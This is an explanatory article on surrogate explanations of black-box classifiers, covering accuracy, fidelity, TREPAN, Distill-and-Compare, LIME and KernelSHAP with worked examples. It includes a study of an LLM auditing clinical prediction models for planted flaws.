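# Surrogate explanations of black-box models: accuracy, fidelity and the search for errors

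## Black-box models, explanations and the two kinds of error

A surrogate explanation is a simple model that an analyst fits to the outputs of a complicated one, so that people can learn from the simple model how the complicated one behaves. The complicated model might estimate who will default on a loan, which tumours are malignant, or which prisoners will reoffend after release. It still makes the predictions, while the surrogate only describes them. The technique belongs to the field of explainable artificial intelligence. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) traces the field back to at least the early 1990s and regards its recent growth with some alarm.

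People ask for explanations because a model can score well on the usual tests while having learned something that nobody should act on. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* points out that most test scores need only the model's predictions and the correct answers. The article gives the example of a model for predicting death from pneumonia, which gave patients a lower risk if they also had asthma. Presumably doctors had treated the asthmatic patients more aggressively, and so fewer of them had died. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first might have withdrawn the treatment that had kept those patients alive.

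### What a classifier does, and what its users can see

A classifier sorts cases into classes, such as spam and legitimate email. From the outside, it is a function $f$ that takes the features of one case, $x$ (for a patient, perhaps age, blood pressure and some test results), and returns a score $f(x)$ between 0 and 1. The score is usually an estimate of the probability that the case is positive, meaning that it belongs to the class one is looking for, such as patients with a disease.

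A learning algorithm uses a training set, a collection of past cases with known labels, to choose an $f$ whose scores fit those labels. The developers then run $f$ on a test set, which they kept out of the training, and count how often the prediction agrees with the true label. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) formally describe this procedure in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* and base their definitions of explanation on it.

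To turn scores into decisions, someone has to choose a threshold $t$. The system then labels a case positive if $f(x) \geq t$ and negative otherwise. *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a page of Google's machine-learning course, gives the example of two emails that score 0.99 and 0.51. Both go to the spam folder if the threshold is 0.5, but only the first does if it is 0.95, even though $f$ is the same.

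A black-box model is a predictive model whose workings its users cannot read. According to Rudin, this can be because the function is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because its owner keeps it secret. Deep neural networks are black boxes because they are complex. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, is a black box because its maker does not publish it. It also takes more than 130 factors as input, which would make it hard to read even if it were published.

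Users who cannot read a model may still have query access to it, meaning they can send it inputs and see the outputs. Suppose an analyst submits the record of a 60-year-old patient and gets back 0.62, then changes only the age, to 50, and gets 0.41. She has learned something about $f$ without seeing its code. Surrogate methods make such queries systematically and on a large scale. How much an analyst can learn this way depends on the terms of access. Guidotti and colleagues list two questions about access that they found too little literature to answer: whether the analyst may query the model at will or only holds a fixed set of past decisions, and whether she knows all the features that the model uses.

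By querying a model many times, an analyst can learn very precisely what it predicts. To judge whether those predictions are right, she also needs the ground truth (the correct label of each case), which comes from the outcome or from an expert, not from the model.

### Explaining a model afterwards, or building one that people can read

An analyst produces a post hoc explanation after training, without changing the model. An interpretable model makes the predictions itself and is simple enough for people to read directly. Guidotti and colleagues treat explaining a black box and building an interpretable model as different problems. The first is reverse engineering, in which the analyst reconstructs an account of decisions that already exist. The second is a design problem, which starts from the training data and doesn't involve a black box.

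Rudin describes an interpretable model as one whose form its designers have constrained so that it is useful to someone or respects what people know about the domain. A short decision tree qualifies, and so does a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. One of her examples is a list of three if-then rules about age and past crimes. But a model's type does not guarantee that people can understand it. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* proposes a strict test, under which a person should be able to work through every calculation from the inputs and parameters in reasonable time. A very deep tree and a linear model with thousands of features both fail this test, and the article suggests that a compact neural network could be more transparent than either.

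People who read an interpretable model are reading the model that makes the decision, and *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) calls such explanations lossless. A surrogate is a second model, so it can disagree with the black box it explains. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025), which counts surrogates among the post hoc methods, warns that such approximations may be unfaithful to the original model's reasoning and so mislead their readers. Fidelity measures how closely a surrogate's predictions match those of the black box, while accuracy compares predictions with the truth.

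Rudin would replace the word "explanation" here with "summaries of predictions" or "trends". A second model can reproduce the first model's outputs while using quite different features, and then it does not explain how the first model computes them. The word has stuck, but her complaint seems fair, and it is safest to read "explanation" as a claim about a model's outputs until somebody shows that it is more than that.

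### Counting the errors

Take an invented hospital with 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have a certain disease. A black-box model scores all of them, and the threshold turns the scores into labels. Later the true diagnoses come in, and the hospital sorts the patients into a table known as a confusion matrix:

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's label: positive | 150 true positives | 80 false positives | 230 |
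| Model's label: negative | 50 false negatives | 720 true negatives | 770 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The false positives are healthy people with a positive label, who may now face tests or treatment they do not need. The false negatives are ill people with a negative label, whom the hospital may send home. Write TP, FP, FN and TN for the four counts. Accuracy is the share of all labels that are correct:

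$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{TP + TN}{TP + FP + FN + TN} = \frac{870}{1000} = 87\%$$

That accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that labelled every patient negative would reach 80% without using any patient data. Accuracy becomes more misleading as the disease becomes rarer. Google notes that if only 1% of cases are positive, a model that always answers "negative" scores 99% and is useless.

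Two other measures look at the errors separately. Sensitivity (also called recall, or the true positive rate) is the share of ill patients that the model catches. Precision, which doctors call positive predictive value, is the share of positive labels that are correct:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN} = \frac{150}{200} = 75\% \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP} = \frac{150}{230} \approx 65\%$$

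So the 87% model misses a quarter of the ill patients, and about a third of its alarms are false. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that sensitivity starts from the true diagnosis, which nobody has on the day of the prediction. The doctor has only the model's label that day, and precision starts from that label.

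A doctor searching for errors sees 230 positive labels, of which 80 are wrong, and 770 negative labels, of which 50 are wrong, but she can't tell from a label whether it is correct. If she rechecks patients at random, she will find an error in roughly one of every three positives but only one of every fifteen negatives. False negatives, often the more dangerous mistakes, are therefore much harder to find by chance.

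These proportions apply to this group of patients and do not transfer well to others. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a guide for clinicians and researchers, warns that predictive values depend on how common a disease is. Suppose the hospital used the same model for screening, where only 20 people in 1,000 are ill, and it still caught 75% of the ill and wrongly flagged 10% of the healthy. It would produce 15 true positives and 98 false positives, so precision would drop from 65% to 13%.

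### Moving the threshold

The hospital can change the balance between the two errors without touching the model. If it raises the threshold, fewer patients get a positive label, so false positives fall and false negatives rise. If it lowers the threshold, the opposite happens. With invented numbers again, the same 1,000 patients might come out like this:

| Threshold | TP | FP | FN | TN | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Precision |
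|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised | 120 | 30 | 80 | 770 | 89% | 60% | 80% |
| Original | 150 | 80 | 50 | 720 | 87% | 75% | 65% |
| Lowered | 170 | 140 | 30 | 660 | 83% | 85% | 55% |

Raising the threshold would give the hospital the highest accuracy, because accuracy counts every error the same, but it would then miss 80 ill patients instead of 50. Suppose that missing an ill patient does nine times as much harm as alarming a healthy one. If each false positive counts as 1 and each false negative as 9, the total harm is 750 with the raised threshold, 530 with the original and 410 with the lowered one. The lowered threshold does the least harm, although it is the least accurate.

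The nine-to-one ratio comes from the use of ADNEX, a model that estimates, before surgery, the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors can use it to choose between advanced and conservative surgery. A commonly recommended threshold is 10%, which Van Calster and colleagues explain means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one that a patient with cancer needed. The thresholds that clinicians from different countries thought reasonable ranged from 5% to 40%.

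The team tested ADNEX on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. At the 10% threshold the model produced 414 true positives, 164 false positives, 296 true negatives and 20 false negatives. Its accuracy was 79%, lower than that of the invented model above, yet it missed fewer than 5% of the cancers where the invented model missed 25% of the ill. (The two groups of patients differ, so this does not rank the models. It only shows how little a bare accuracy figure tells a doctor.)

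ADNEX's probabilities were too low for these women, who had 23% more cancers than the probabilities predicted. When the researchers corrected for this, the probabilities moved closer to the truth and sensitivity improved, but accuracy at the 10% threshold got worse. They call accuracy an "improper" measure at such a threshold, meaning that a model with wrong probabilities can be expected to score higher on it than a model with the right ones.

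A hospital that hasn't settled on a threshold can still compare two models by the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, or AUC. The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate, the share of healthy people labelled positive, as $t$ moves from 1 down to 0. Google's *Classification*, another page of the course, explains the AUC as the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

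ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91. If every woman with a malignant tumour is paired with every woman with a benign one, there are almost 200,000 pairs, and the model gave the higher probability to the woman with cancer in about 91% of them. The AUC depends only on the order of the probabilities, not their size. Van Calster and colleagues observe that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would not change the AUC. No woman would then reach the 10% threshold, and the model would miss all 434 cancers.

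### Three claims about surrogates

The case for surrogate explanations rests on three claims, and they need different kinds of evidence.

A surrogate describes the black-box model without altering it. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, give unobtrusiveness as the key idea of post hoc methods in general, but they report that some techniques that depend on the internals of a particular kind of model can interfere with it and make its predictions worse. Methods that need only query access have no obvious way to do this, since they only send inputs and record outputs.

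It follows that explaining a model this way does not reduce its accuracy. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* lists as an advantage of the post hoc approach that people can interpret opaque models "without sacrificing predictive performance". In the invented hospital, the model labels 870 patients correctly both before and after a surrogate is fitted to it. This is more a matter of logic than of experiment, and it leaves open whether an interpretable model would also have labelled 870 correctly.

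The remaining claim is that explanations help people notice when a model is wrong. Developers show explanations to doctors and loan officers in this hope, and *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* (2022) describes the purpose of explanations as showing users a model's strengths and weaknesses. For the invented hospital, the claim would mean that doctors who see explanations pick out more of the 80 false positives and 50 false negatives than doctors who see only the labels, without overruling too many of the 870 correct labels. An explanation could help with that, but it could also make a wrong label look well founded, and calculations on the model's outputs can't show which happens more often.

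## Global surrogates: a simple model of the whole black box

A global surrogate $g$ describes a black-box model $f$ over the whole range of its inputs. *ReasonX* (2026), which describes a tool for querying explanations, builds one in a few lines of Python. The code trains a neural network, uses it to label the training cases, and fits a decision tree with at most three levels of questions to those labels instead of the original ones.

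### Fitting one model to another model's outputs

At the invented hospital, the analyst would start by choosing inputs, say the records of the 1,000 patients. She runs every record through $f$ and writes down the label that comes back. She puts the true diagnoses aside, even if she has them. Then she picks a family $G$ of readable models, such as decision trees with at most 15 questions, and looks for the member that best reproduces what $f$ returned:

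$$\hat{g} = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(g(x_i),\, f(x_i)\big)$$

Here $L$ is a penalty for disagreement, for example 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they match. The formula is the same as for ordinary training, except that $f(x_i)$ replaces the true label. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) points out that software which finds an optimal tree or rule list for true labels could therefore do the same for a black box's outputs. After the fitting, the analyst runs both models on records not used in it and checks how often they agree, because a tree can memorise the cases it was fitted to.

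So $g$ is trained to reproduce $f$'s 230 positive labels, not the 200 actual cases of illness. $f$ wrongly labels 80 healthy patients positive and 50 ill patients negative, and $g$ should reproduce these 130 errors because they are part of how $f$ behaves. Suppose $f$ labels almost everyone on a certain heart drug positive, for no good medical reason, and this accounts for most of the 80 false positives. A tree that fits $f$'s labels well will probably contain a question about the drug, and a doctor who reads the tree may notice that the question makes no sense. A tree fitted to the diagnoses would gain nothing from including that question. Because $f$ is 87% accurate, a perfect copy of it would be right about only 870 of the 1,000 patients. A model that got every diagnosis right would agree with $f$ on only those 870 patients, so it would describe $f$ less well.

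The analyst can also fit $g$ to the scores instead of the labels, which depend on the threshold. Raising the threshold as in the previous section reduces the number of positive labels from 230 to 150, and lowering it increases the number to 310. A tree fitted to the original labels does not describe $f$ at either of these other thresholds.

### TREPAN: growing a tree by querying a network

True diagnoses are expensive, but an analyst with query access can get $f$'s label for as many made-up patients as she likes. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) describes TREPAN, a tree-building algorithm that uses such queries. Ordinary tree algorithms split the training cases into smaller and smaller groups, so the questions near the bottom of the tree rest on very few cases. Before TREPAN chooses a question, it tops up the group to at least 1,000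 cases by generating random ones that satisfy every answer on the path to that point and getting the network's label for each.

It also grows the tree where growth helps most. For each node $n$ it computes

$$\text{reach}(n) \times \big(1 - \text{fidelity}(n)\big)$$

which is the share of cases that arrive at the node, times the share of those on which tree and network disagree. A node that 30% of cases reach, with 80% agreement, scores 0.06. It goes ahead of a node that 5% of cases reach with 50% agreement, which scores 0.025. The questions can take the form "do at least two of these three conditions hold?", and in the experiments Craven and Shavlik stopped every tree at 15 questions. They compared the results with C4.5, a standard algorithm that they ran on the true labels:

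| Data set | Network's accuracy | C4.5 tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (DNA) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein coding (DNA) | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The trees fitted to the networks' labels were more accurate than the trees fitted to the true ones, and the difference was significant on every dataset except the promoter data. Presumably the unlimited supply of labels helped. On the protein data the TREPAN trees also averaged 10 questions, compared with 155 for C4.5, although TREPAN's questions are more complicated. The fidelity results are less reassuring, since a tree that agrees with its network on 85.7% of cases gives a different answer for one case in seven.

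TREPAN draws each feature of its made-up cases separately, so it can produce combinations that no real case has. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, instead draw new cases from a mixture of bell curves fitted to the training data, which preserves some of the relationships between features. They extracted a 31-node tree from a random forest (a black-box model that combines many decision trees) that predicted diabetes risk from 384 features. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree predicted low risk for those with any of several unrelated diagnoses, such as nail fungus, and high risk for the rest. A physician told the researchers that these conditions have no known link to diabetes, and suggested that patients with such a diagnosis had at least seen a doctor in the past year, who might have helped them lower their risk. The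 researchers confirmed that the forest had the same pattern. This is about the best a surrogate can do, because reading it revealed a rule in the black box that nobody should act on. The forest was a weak predictor, with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity) of only 0.24.

### Distill-and-Compare: working without queries

Makers of commercial risk scores seldom let outsiders query their models freely, so an analyst may have only a fixed set of past decisions. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for this case. It needs a data set that gives each person's features, the black box's score and the true outcome. Two models of the same readable type are fitted to these data. The surrogate, called the mimic model, reproduces the scores, and the outcome model predicts the true outcomes.

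The surrogate and the outcome model are both generalised additive models, which add up one curve $h_i$ for each feature and, optionally, terms for some pairs of features. The analyst can therefore subtract one model from the other, curve by curve. Where the surrogate's curve for age lies above the outcome model's, the black box assigns more risk at that age than the outcomes justify. The true labels, which the analyst set aside when fitting the surrogate, are used only to fit the outcome model.

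Tan and colleagues first tried the method on models whose contents they partly knew. One was a published rule for guessing whether a person stopped by the New York police has a weapon. The rule gives 3 points for a suspicious object and 1 point each for two other signs. The surrogate was given 40 features, and it recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1 and set the rest to zero. For a Chicago Police risk score, it was given 16 features and put weight only on the 8 that the department says it uses.

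The surrogate matched COMPAS, the court tool whose maker keeps it secret, much less closely. Its typical error (root mean squared error) was 2 points on a scale from 1 to 10, and a random forest, which did not have to be readable, did no better. Adding 3,000 people to the fitting data barely changed this. A statistical test suggested that COMPAS uses features missing from the data, which the news organisation ProPublica had obtained through a public records request. The comparison still turned up differences. For instance, COMPAS appeared to give 18- and 19-year-olds a low risk, while the outcomes suggested that the youngest people had the highest. Because the surrogate is typically two points off, it seems wiser to treat such differences as leads to investigate. Tan and colleagues list several possible causes for each and say that they cannot tell which is right without further tests.

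### Three relatives of the global surrogate

Other kinds of model share the name or the procedure:

| | Fitted to | Do people have to read it? | What makes the predictions in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global surrogate | A black box's outputs | Yes | The black box |
| Engineering emulator | A simulation's outputs | No | The emulator, to save time |
| Distilled replacement | A larger model's outputs | No | The distilled model |
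| Interpretable model | True labels | Yes | The interpretable model |

Engineers also use "surrogate model" to mean a fast substitute for a simulation that may take hours or days to run. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) compares 16 of these by how well they predict, and some, such as ensembles of many models, are themselves hard to interpret. Engineers also use "fidelity" to mean closeness to the real system, and *Axioms for Model Fidelity Evaluation* (2025) states as an axiom that a surrogate always has less of it than the model that generated it. Fidelity to the black box, however, can be perfect. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* reports a method by Vidal and Schiffer that turns a random forest into the smallest single decision tree with identical outputs everywhere, though that tree may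 still be too large to read.

Distillation uses the same fitting procedure to replace a model. *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020) distinguishes distillation for explanation from the method of Hinton and colleagues, which compresses an ensemble of neural networks into one network that is no easier to read. If the hospital used a surrogate that agrees with $f$ on 94% of patients to make the decisions, 60 patients in 1,000 would get a different label.

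An interpretable model can look identical to a surrogate, as with the C4.5 trees and the outcome models above. A reader who finds a decision tree in a report needs to know which labels it was trained on, because she can't tell from the tree alone whether it describes the patients or a black box.

### GPT-6 Astra as the analyst

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (November 2026), Liu and Yang gave the analyst's job to GPT-6 Astra, a large language model (LLM) from OpenAI. They used records from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries. They trained eight clean models to predict outcomes from 25 facts about each patient on entry. Four kinds of model (a logistic regression, a boosted additive model, boosted trees and a neural network) were each trained for two outcomes, death within six months and death or dependency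 at six months.

They made three flawed copies of each clean model. One underestimated a subgroup's risk, one reversed the effect of a known risk factor such as age, and one had an abrupt step at an arbitrary value of a variable such as blood pressure. They measured everything in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ for a risk $p$. The subgroup flaw subtracted 1 from the log-odds, which turns a 20% risk into about 8%.

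GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times without knowing which had flaws. It could run code to query the model with made-up patients, but had no access to the model's weights, to files or to the internet. It had to return a surrogate formula, a list of problems and a list of unexpected relationships. Liu and Yang had fixed the judging rules in advance, and a program applied them.

They measured agreement by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the black box's log-odds that the surrogate reproduces. GPT-6 Astra's surrogates averaged 0.976 on patients outside the training set, compared with 0.959 for a surrogate that an analyst fitted by a standard method. For a patient at 20% risk, GPT-6 Astra's formula typically differed from the black box by about two percentage points, and the analyst's by about three. The neural networks were the hardest to describe, with an $R^2$ of 0.941,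 and letting GPT-6 Astra work with the weights of two of them hardly helped.

GPT-6 Astra's formulas were also about three times as long, with a median of 128 terms against 42. About 25 of the 128 terms were products of two inputs, compared with two in the analyst's formula. The extra terms presumably account for some of the advantage in $R^2$. The study did not include a 128-term surrogate from ordinary fitting software, so we can't tell how much of the advantage reflects skill.

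GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. The three misses were all on the same model, whose reversed effect was the smallest of those planted. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the effective sample size is 24 flawed models, and the 95% interval for the detection rate is 80% to 99%.

It reported a great deal besides. Of 1,089 problem reports that the program could check, 655 (60%) failed, where Liu and Yang had expected at most 10%. The main reason was a mismatch between the reports and the check. To pass, a reported step or subgroup had to shift the model's average log-odds by at least 0.25, roughly the difference between a 20% and a 24% risk. Most reports described something smaller or more local, such as a little step at one age, and the boosted trees and boosted additive models consist of little steps by construction. When the researchers went back to the failed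 reports, they sorted them like this:

| What the model did | Failed reports |
|---|---|
| The reported effect existed on average but was under 0.25 | 412 |
| The effect held only for some patients (at least 5%) | 79 |
| The check did not find the effect | 164 |

The last row accounts for 15% of all checkable reports, so at most that share were outright inventions. However, the researchers chose these categories after seeing the results. A doctor with a list of ten problems also still has to find the one that matters, which was at the top of the list in 68 of the 69 successful runs. This ranking is less helpful than it seems, because GPT-6 Astra also listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on clean models, and in 11 runs the check did not find the top-listed problem in the model.

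A script that Liu and Yang wrote to find the flaws found all 24, and none of its 45 reports failed the check. The comparison favours the script because Liu and Yang knew the three kinds of flaw, gave it a list of established risk factors and had it report using the same measures as the check. GPT-6 Astra had neither a search procedure nor the list, but its prompt named the three kinds of flaw, so the study doesn't show what it would find without being told what kinds to look for.

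A surrogate describes the model, not the patients. A flexible model picks up noise, so a faithful surrogate includes that noise too. GPT-6 Astra read 601 unexpected relationships out of the clean models, and 11% of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of random pairs of inputs.

### Whether anyone can read 128 terms

A formula of 128 terms would probably fail the strict test in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, since few people would work through it by hand, and people struggle with much shorter formulas. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked people to guess the apartment prices a linear model would predict. The model used two features or eight, and people either saw its coefficients or did not. Those who saw two coefficients guessed best, while those who saw eight did worse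 than people who saw none. The researchers had not planned this last comparison, but a second experiment gave the same result.

Still, the number of terms probably makes the stroke surrogates look worse than they are. Of the 25 inputs, 21 are yes-or-no facts that need only one number each. The other four are age, blood pressure, hours since the stroke and the number of deficits that doctors could not assess. These four can take up dozens of terms because the formula builds bent lines from short straight pieces, but each can be shown on a screen as a single curve. A typical formula should therefore come down to about 21 numbers, four curves and 25 products. *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) presents surrogates of neural networks in this way, with one shape per feature. A clinician could look through four curves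 in a few minutes. The products are harder because each makes the effect of one input depend on another.

The form of a surrogate can matter more than its length. Bastani and colleagues compared their 31-node diabetes tree with a much shorter list of if-then rules by asking 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning questions about both. The students did better with the tree. When asked which part of the explanation applied to patients on arthritis medication, 91% answered correctly for the tree but only 65% for the list, where every rule depends on the ones above it.

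If the reader is a program, length matters less. *Agentic-imodels* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) scores models by whether an LLM can answer questions about a model's predictions from its printed text alone. These models learn from true labels, but the same test would work for surrogates. However, a program that can query $f$ can get such answers directly, so it has less need of a surrogate.

*Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) observes that high-fidelity surrogates often grow too large for people to read, and advises analysts to supply a readable summary alongside. Liu and Yang call their long formulas testable descriptions that a clinician could not take in at a glance. That seems right, since a program can check such a formula and an analyst can plot it, but a doctor would need a shorter version, which would agree with the black box less often.

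Even a surrogate with 128 terms may leave out what a doctor most needs to know. GPT-6 Astra reported the planted flaws in a list of problems separate from its surrogate. One flawed model underestimated the risk of patients aged 65 or over who had both dysphasia (trouble with language) and hemianopia (loss of half the field of vision). The surrogate could not express this flaw exactly, because the flaw depends on three inputs and the format allowed products of two at most. The flaw affected 7% of patients, so a surrogate could approximate it poorly and still agree closely with the model on the other 93%.

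## Local surrogates: a simple model of one prediction

A doctor who doubts a label usually wants to know about one patient, and a surrogate of the whole model may fit $f$ worst for that patient. A local surrogate describes $f$ only near one input. This is easier because a function that is complicated overall can be close to linear in a small enough neighbourhood, so a linear model with a few terms may be enough.

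*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the best-known method of this kind, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). "Model-agnostic" means it needs only query access, so it works equally well on a neural network, a random forest or a secret commercial score. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) counted more than 21,000 citations of LIME by January 2025.

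### How LIME works

LIME first rewrites the case as a row of on/off features that a person can understand, whatever $f$ takes as input. Each feature is a word in an email, or a patch of similar pixels, called a superpixel, in an image. For a patient, it might be a fact such as taking a certain drug. Every feature is on in the original case, so the case becomes a row of ones, $x' = (1, 1, \dots, 1)$.

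LIME then makes new cases by switching off features at random. To switch off a word it deletes the word, and to switch off a patch it greys the patch out. It turns each on/off row $z'$ back into an ordinary input $z$, sends $z$ to $f$ and records the score. Samples that resemble the original should count for more, so each one gets a weight

$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

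where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ is a width that the analyst chooses. A sample identical to the case has weight 1, a sample at distance $\sigma$ has weight 0.37, and one at twice that distance has weight 0.02.

The last step fits a simple model to the weighted samples:

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g), \qquad \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z, z'} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

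$G$ is the family of allowed surrogates, here linear models, which give each on/off feature one coefficient. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ adds up the squared differences between $f$ and $g$, each multiplied by its closeness weight. The complexity penalty $\Omega(g)$ keeps the surrogate readable. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero for up to $K$ features and to infinity beyond that. Finding the best $K$ features exactly would take too long, so LIME picks them with the Lasso (a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero) and then fits their coefficients by weighted least squares. With 5,000 samples, explaining one prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest took under three seconds on a laptop.

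"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, describes a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. For one post, LIME gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier got 94% of the held-out posts right, so its accuracy did not reveal that it relied on irrelevant words.

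The on/off features also limit what LIME can explain. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no set of patches explains the label, because the tone covers the whole picture.

### Four queries, worked by hand

Suppose $f$ gives one patient at the invented hospital a score of 0.9, and the on/off features are a heart drug and high blood pressure. Two features give only four combinations, so the analyst can query $f$ on all of them. The analyst halves a combination's weight for each feature that is off.

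| Heart drug | High blood pressure | Score from $f$ | Weight | Linear surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 0.9 | 1 | 0.878 |
| on | off | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.644 |
| off | on | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.444 |
| off | off | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.211 |

The weighted least-squares fit is

$$g(z') = 0.211 + 0.433\, z'_{\text{drug}} + 0.233\, z'_{\text{pressure}}$$

The drug's coefficient is a weighted average of two differences. The drug raises the score by 0.5 (from 0.4 to 0.9) when blood pressure is on, and by 0.3 (from 0.3 to 0.6) when it is off. The rows with blood pressure on have twice the total weight of the others, so the average is $(2 \times 0.5 + 0.3)/3 = 0.433$. The same calculation for blood pressure gives $(2 \times 0.3 + 0.1)/3 = 0.233$.

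The surrogate predicts 0.878 for the patient, where $f$ returns 0.9. It can't get closer under these weights because the two features reinforce each other. Starting from 0.3, the drug alone adds 0.3 and blood pressure alone adds 0.1, but together they add 0.6. A linear model has no term for the extra 0.2, so the fit spreads the error over all four rows.

### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

A doctor may want an explanation whose parts add up to the actual score. Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, divide a joint payoff among players, and *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applies them to features. The calculation starts with all features off, which gives a score of 0.3, and switches them on one at a time. If the drug comes first, it adds 0.3, and blood pressure then adds another 0.3. If blood pressure comes first, it adds 0.1, and the drug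 then adds 0.5. Averaged over the two orders, the drug gets 0.4 and blood pressure gets 0.2. These sum to 0.6, the difference between the starting score of 0.3 and the actual score of 0.9.

For $M$ features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(M - |S| - 1)!}{M!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

where $S$ runs over every set of the other features and $f(S)$ is the score with only the features in $S$ on. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

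Lundberg and Lee show that no other way of assigning one number per feature has all three of these properties. The numbers, plus a base value for when every feature is off, add up to the score. A feature that is absent gets zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every context, its number does not fall.

They also found that a linear surrogate can recover these values. Their method, KernelSHAP, drops the complexity penalty and replaces LIME's closeness weights with

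$$\pi(z') = \frac{M - 1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M - |z'|)}$$

where $|z'|$ is the number of features that are on. The denominator is zero when everything is on or everything is off, so those two samples get infinite weight. In practice the software turns them into exact constraints. In the example, the base value must be 0.3 and the two coefficients must sum to 0.6. The other two samples have equal weight. On its own, the drug's row would call for a coefficient of 0.3 and the blood-pressure row for 0.1, which together fall 0.2 short of 0.6. Least squares splits the shortfall evenly, and the answer is again 0.4 and 0.2.

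The same four queries give coefficients of 0.433 and 0.233 under LIME and 0.4 and 0.2 under KernelSHAP. KernelSHAP's surrogate is exact for the patient and for the case with everything off, but it is 0.1 too high on both middle rows. Its loss under LIME's weights is more than twice that of the LIME fit.

The LIME coefficient measures how much the score changes, on average over inputs like this patient, when the drug goes from off to on. The Shapley value is the part of the gap between 0.3 and 0.9 that is credited to the drug. Neither gives the doctor the score $f$ would return for this patient without the drug. She can get that score by querying $f$ directly, which returns 0.4, a drop of 0.5.

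The two methods can differ much more than this. In *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) studied a detector that returns 1 only if every part of a shape is visible. If the shape covers $p$ patches, LIME gives each patch a coefficient of about $1/2^{p-1}$, while the Shapley formula gives $1/p$. For five patches, LIME gives about 0.06 and the Shapley formula gives 0.2. A reader of the LIME output could easily conclude that none of the five patches mattered much, even though greying out any one of them changes the score from 1 to 0.

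KernelSHAP is also less local than the word "surrogate" might suggest. With four features, a sample with one feature on has weight 0.25, and so does a sample with three on, although the second is much more like the patient. The surrogate is fitted for one patient, but its weights do not concentrate on samples like her. The choice of weights matters a good deal. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, a 2016 paper, reports that Shapley weights and LIME's weights distribute non-linear effects quite differently.

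Computing exact Shapley values requires all $2^M$ combinations of $M$ features, which is over a million for 20 features. *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) explains that KernelSHAP therefore samples the combinations, favouring those with high weight. The values still add up to the score, but they are estimates.

### What counts as near

The halving of the weights in the example was arbitrary. Here is what happens to the linear fit if each feature that is off multiplies the weight by some other number:

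| Weight factor per feature off | Drug | Blood pressure | Prediction for the patient ($f$: 0.9) | Prediction with both off ($f$: 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all samples equal) | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.850 | 0.250 |
| 0.5 | 0.433 | 0.233 | 0.878 | 0.211 |
| 0.1 | 0.482 | 0.282 | 0.898 | 0.135 |

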